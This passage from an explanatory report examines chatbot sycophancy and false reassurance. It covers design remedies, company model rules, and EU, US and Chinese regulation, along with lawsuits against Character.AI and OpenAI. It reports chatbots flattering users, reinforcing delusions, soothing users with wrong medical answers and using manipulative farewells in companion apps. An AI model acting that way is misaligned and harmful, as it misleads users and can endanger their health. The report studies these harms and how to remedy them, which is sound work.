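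Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in the 2021 study "To Trust or to Think". They asked 199 people to choose a substitute for an ingredient in a meal, with help from an AI system. Some participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

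People gave the lowest ratings to the forced-reflection designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that tested these designs by user ratings would probably drop them. The designs were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy mental effort, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that this group is already more prone to overreliance.

The task also gave participants something to think about while they waited. Someone with an unfamiliar symptom may have no useful first guess, so an enforced pause would only delay the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend adding friction, such as an extra click, at critical decision points. This would annoy users less than slowing down every answer, but the system must identify which decisions are critical.

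In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that encourage users to take a break during long sessions. These might interrupt a delusional conversation that has lasted for hours, but they can't do much for someone who asks one question about chest pain and gets a soothing answer within a minute.

### Warnings about sycophancy itself

A provider could warn users that the chatbot may just be agreeing with them, or restrict the chatbot to true statements. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* tests both remedies in simulation. The second represents a product that looks up facts and cites its sources but is still tuned for approval. According to IBTimes UK's *Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?*, false certainty remained common with either remedy, because a truthful chatbot can still pick the facts that support what the user already thinks.

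A warning works only if people know how much to discount the replies. In the earlier example of a user deciding about a claim, honest replies support the correct side 60% of the time. If half of all replies echo the user's view, a user who knows this should multiply the odds in favour of their view by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, after each supportive reply. A user who read a vague warning and guesses that 10% of replies are echoes will multiply the odds by 0.64/0.46, or 1.39, which is not far from the 1.5 for a user who got no warning.

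A warning such as "This chatbot may be sycophantic" is therefore a weak safeguard. Publishing how often the chatbot is sycophantic on a given kind of question would be a stronger one, but few people would use that rate to work out how much to trust an answer during a personal conversation, such as one about their marriage.

### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, says they should help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. It also says the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section saying that its models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

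The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution also forbids flattery and tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

Outsiders can test OpenAI's rule about phrasing by asking the same question in two ways. Anthropic's standard, that people would on reflection endorse their reliance on Claude, covers more of the problem but is harder to check. Someone with a false sense of security doesn't know they are mistaken, so they would probably endorse their reliance sincerely.

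Both documents mainly describe what the model should do, but a developer's choices can work against that guidance. For example, a model may follow a rule against seeking engagement while its developer picks the next version by how many users return each day.

The evidence of compliance is partial. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, which brings it closer to what OpenAI's rules require. Anthropic's record is mixed, since Sharma and colleagues found that one of its reward models barely changed the share of disempowering answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic published its January constitution.

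*Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, an article by the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all measure how much their systems flatter users. In Google's own tests, the newest Gemini model falls short of the score the company considers well balanced. Such a target is useful because outsiders can see when a company misses it.

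The same article describes 192 questions that researchers in Würzburg put to several chatbots. In each, someone described their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justified it and asked whether it was right. The chatbots objected in about nine cases out of ten, but some agreed in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models were at least a year old and were tested only on single messages, so the results are weak evidence of whether current products follow their rules in long conversations.

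### Optimising for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Users would be free to choose this mode. They would also pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

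One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeating it over several weeks may keep the user from facing the truth. Rating each answer separately would not reveal this.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals that could, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Features of each reply** that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's view. Researchers would still have to confirm that these features lead to better outcomes.
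- **A model that predicts how a conversation will end** from its first part, so that training can reward early replies for later results.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations** by what followed, such as less regret. These need people to report back over time.

Gabriel and colleagues likewise treat alignment as involving the user, the developer and society as well as the assistant, so pleasing the user is not enough. But well-being is much harder to measure than approval. Suppose 40% of users come to regret the advice they took, and 10% of those users answer a follow-up survey, while 30% of the rest do. Only about 18% of respondents would then report regret. A developer relying on that survey could end up optimising for the satisfaction of respondents rather than the well-being of all users.

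Better follow-up would require more personal data, and Anderson and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection. They propose collecting as little as possible, and only from people who agree. They also point out that companies already shape users' lives by optimising for engagement and retention, without checking the long-term effects. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't show that the proposed measures would be accurate enough to train on.

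Another objection is that the company would be deciding what is good for people. An assistant that pushes a user to reconcile with a relative, or to leave a job, relies on values that people dispute. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode and could leave it at any time, but concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They want companies to state what each mode optimises for and to have the defaults audited.

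Making the mode optional limits both paternalism and the benefit, because people who choose a coach already want to be challenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models wrongly agreed more than twice as often with users who seemed closed to disagreement, and those users would probably stay with the concierge. Anderson and colleagues would leave the default unchanged, so a company could offer the better mode and still train the default assistant, which most people use, to win users' approval.

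## What do laws and regulators require?

Providers can ignore most of these remedies unless a law or a court makes them act. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or China outright forbids a chatbot from sounding more reliable than it is. A provider that gives users a false sense of security usually breaks the law only if it also does something else, such as using a manipulative technique, advertising falsely or selling a defective product.

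### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Germany's regulator sets out four conditions in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
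3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that talks someone out of seeing a doctor could meet the third and fourth conditions. The second is harder to meet, because a model that is merely bad at medicine uses no technique, so the ban does not cover ordinary error. If the model learned to soothe people because they rated soothing answers highly, the provider may never have intended to manipulate anyone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without such an intention. But a provider could still cite the word "purposefully" to argue that a side effect of training is not a technique.

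Recital 29 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes harms that build up over time, which could matter for long delusional conversations. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Regulators impose these fines, and the Act does not give injured users a right to compensation.

### European consumer and product law

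Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and so cause a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken (Legal 500, *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An advertisement that exaggerates a chatbot's medical accuracy could easily meet this test if it persuades people to subscribe. A wrong answer about a symptom fits less well, because the user is deciding whether to see a doctor, not whether to buy the chatbot.

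On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), adults could switch off four kinds of engagement-maximising feature, including those that simulate personal relationships, and minors would not get them at all. These limits address attachment and overuse. Someone who switched off a chatbot's friendly persona could still receive confident wrong answers, though perhaps fewer if warmth had made the model less accurate.

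The proposal's rules on AI agents that make purchases come closer to addressing unearned trust. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). That would cover the imagined holiday-booking assistant that favours hotels in return for payment. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after they enter into force.

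The new Product Liability Directive matters more to injured users. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. Models released earlier remain covered by the 1985 directive unless the company later modifies them substantially.

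It is unclear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect, because the directive's recitals exclude information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot provider could rely on this ruling. An injured user could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the purpose of a chatbot's software is to produce answers.

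### American regulators and companion laws

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. This power directly covers unwarranted reassurance in marketing, but it is less clear whether a chatbot saying "you can rely on this" in a private conversation counts as a claim by the company.

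In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about companion chatbots and young people. It asked about safety testing, age limits and commercial design, according to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*. The answers could reveal how companies tune for engagement, but the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must:

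- tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm;
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

From July 2027 operators must also report annually on their suicide prevention measures. People injured by a violation can sue. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed this. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion is not human and a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Both laws deal with impersonation and self-harm, so an operator can comply with either even if its chatbot wrongly tells an adult that chest pain is nothing to worry about.

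Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would go further. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. It would also require chatbots to state regularly that they do not provide medical, legal or financial services, which might correct users' false sense of security. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings.

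### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Without such a federal law, American courts have to decide whether older rules on defective products apply to chatbots. The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long use of Character.AI.

The judge treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

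The ruling gives claimants a reason to focus on training, because a reward that made the model prefer comforting answers looks more like a design feature than the answers themselves do. An answer such as "That is probably harmless" looks like an idea expressed within the app.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, and National Law Review reports that they also attack its "sycophantic design". That argument is close to claim 2, that optimising for approval raises reassurance faster than reliability. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. If the court agreed, ChatGPT would fall outside traditional product liability.

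Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers two related suits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a more recent medical case. The table lists the main allegations.

| Case | Allegation against the chatbot | Legal theory | Last reported step |
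|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Negligence, defective product, unfair trade practices | Settled |
| Raine | Failed to disengage from a 16-year-old who died by suicide | Product liability | In a San Francisco state court in early 2026 |
| Soelberg and Adams estates | Confirmed a man's belief that his mother was spying on him, before he killed her and himself | Product liability and, in state court, consumer fraud | Judge let the federal suit continue beside the state one, April 2026 |
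| Winters | Reassured a man with symptoms of blood clots | Negligence, strict product liability, privacy, unfair competition | Filed July 2026 |
| Epilepsy death | Designed a schedule for reducing anti-seizure medicine | Practising medicine without a licence | Filed October 2026 |

The case of Winters, the Florida pastor, is the clearest test of false reassurance. He is seeking damages and an order that could make OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o and suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors certify them as safe, according to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*. In his complaint, which remains unproven, he blames the chatbot's "sycophantic nature" and says its confident tone and religious language led him to ignore relatives and friends who urged him to get help, according to IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'*.

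### China's rules on companion services

China regulates design goals more directly through its Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not design services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They must also let users leave promptly and not continue the conversation to obstruct them, which would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) adds that providers must be able to detect and warn of excessive dependence.

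The Measures also forbid "excessively catering to users", which could cover sycophancy, depending on how the clause is translated. Latham & Watkins' version joins catering, dependence and damage to real relationships with "and", whereas *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) uses "or". If a violation requires damage to relationships, a flattering answer about a symptom would normally fall outside this clause. A separate clause might cover such an answer, because it forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

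The Measures exclude question-answering tools, work assistants and customer service that involve no continuing emotional interaction. The same wrong medical answer could therefore fall within the rules if a virtual partner gave it, but not if a question-answering tool did. Mondaq notes that a product labelled a "work assistant" could still be covered if it remembers employees' emotions and maintains a relationship with them.

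The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. For a service with one million registered users, that is three cents per user. In serious cases, authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

### One wrong answer under each rule

Suppose Anna asks a general-purpose chatbot about pain in her calf. It replies that the pain is harmless, so she stays at home. Three days later she is in hospital with a blood clot that a doctor would have found. The table shows who could act under the main rules in each place she might live.

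| Rule | Who could act | What they would have to show | Must they prove optimisation for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Regulator | Manipulative or deceptive technique, distorted decision, significant harm | Not formally, but it may be the best evidence of a technique |
| EU product liability | Anna | Defect, injury, causal link | No |
| EU unfair practices law | Anna, consumer groups or authorities | Misleading practice that affected a transactional decision | No |
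| US negligence law | Anna | Duty of care, carelessness, causation, injury | No, but it could show that the provider ignored a known risk |
| US strict product liability | Anna | That the chatbot is a product and that a defect injured her | Only if she says the training was the defect |
| FTC Act | FTC | Misleading and important claim to consumers | No |
| California's SB 243 | Anna, if it is a companion chatbot | Injury caused by breach of a specific duty | No, but the wrong answer breaches none of the duties listed above |
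| China's Measures | Regulator | A companion service that broke one of the prohibitions | Evidence of design goals would help |

Anna's case is simpler than many others because she was physically injured. According to Mondaq, a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because New York product liability law requires physical injury.

She would still have to prove that the answer made a difference. People often fail to act on a chatbot's correct suggestion, so the provider could argue that she would have stayed at home anyway. It could also point to its terms of use. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat ChatGPT as a "sole source of truth", according to IBTimes UK. In Europe, however, the Product Liability Directive does not let companies exclude liability by contract.

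If Anna blames training on approval, she must also show that it caused this answer. Suppose a model without that training would give false comfort in 20 of 100 similar conversations, and the trained model does so in 30. The training accounts for 10 of the 30 wrong answers, so the chance that it caused hers is one in three. American civil courts usually require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not. On these statistics alone, the training would have to more than double the rate of false comfort. (This assumes that it never prevented a wrong answer that the untrained model would have given.)

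The available experiments suggest that this would often be difficult. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, training for warmth increased the error rate on medical questions by 8.6 percentage points. That would more than double the error rate only if the original rate was below 8.6%. Anna would therefore do better to argue, where the law allows it, that a chatbot that gives such answers is defective regardless of what caused them.

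If a claimant did need to compare the two versions, only the provider would have them. Claimants in American courts can demand internal documents, which might include A/B tests and the weights given to user ratings. The EU directive lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect if the company refuses. According to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Digital Fairness Act would let a judge or authority demand information about how an online practice is designed and how it affects consumers.

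### Vagueness, free speech and cost

Rules against "excessive" catering or "material" distortion don't give engineers a clear limit on how much a chatbot may agree with users. Negligence law is also vague, but courts have long applied it to doctors and car makers. A provider unsure of the limit might make its chatbot tell everybody to see a doctor, especially if the provider can be sued for false reassurance but not for needless alarm. Requiring companies to publish how often their chatbots give false reassurance on an agreed test would be more precise, although a company could tune its model to that test.

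In the United States, rules about what a chatbot may say also raise free-speech objections. Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that users have a right to receive its chatbot's speech. The court let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for content supplied by others, is a weaker defence because the chatbot writes the answer itself. According to National Law Review, it is unlikely to succeed. American courts generally accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product more readily than limits on expression, which is another advantage of publishing error rates.

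Strict rules can also remove services that people value. OpenAI's spokesperson said of Winters's suit that blaming chatbots risks "getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools", according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Preyed on Pastor's Faith' and Left Him Hours From Death*. In China, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion features in their main chatbots before the Measures took effect, according to 세계일보's *‘AI 연인’과 사랑에 빠진 中 청년들…정부가 강제 이별시킨다*. Some users wrote that they had lost relationships built over several years, and one reported crying every day. Their distress is evidence of the dependence that worried the regulators, but it is also a harm caused by ending that dependence so abruptly.
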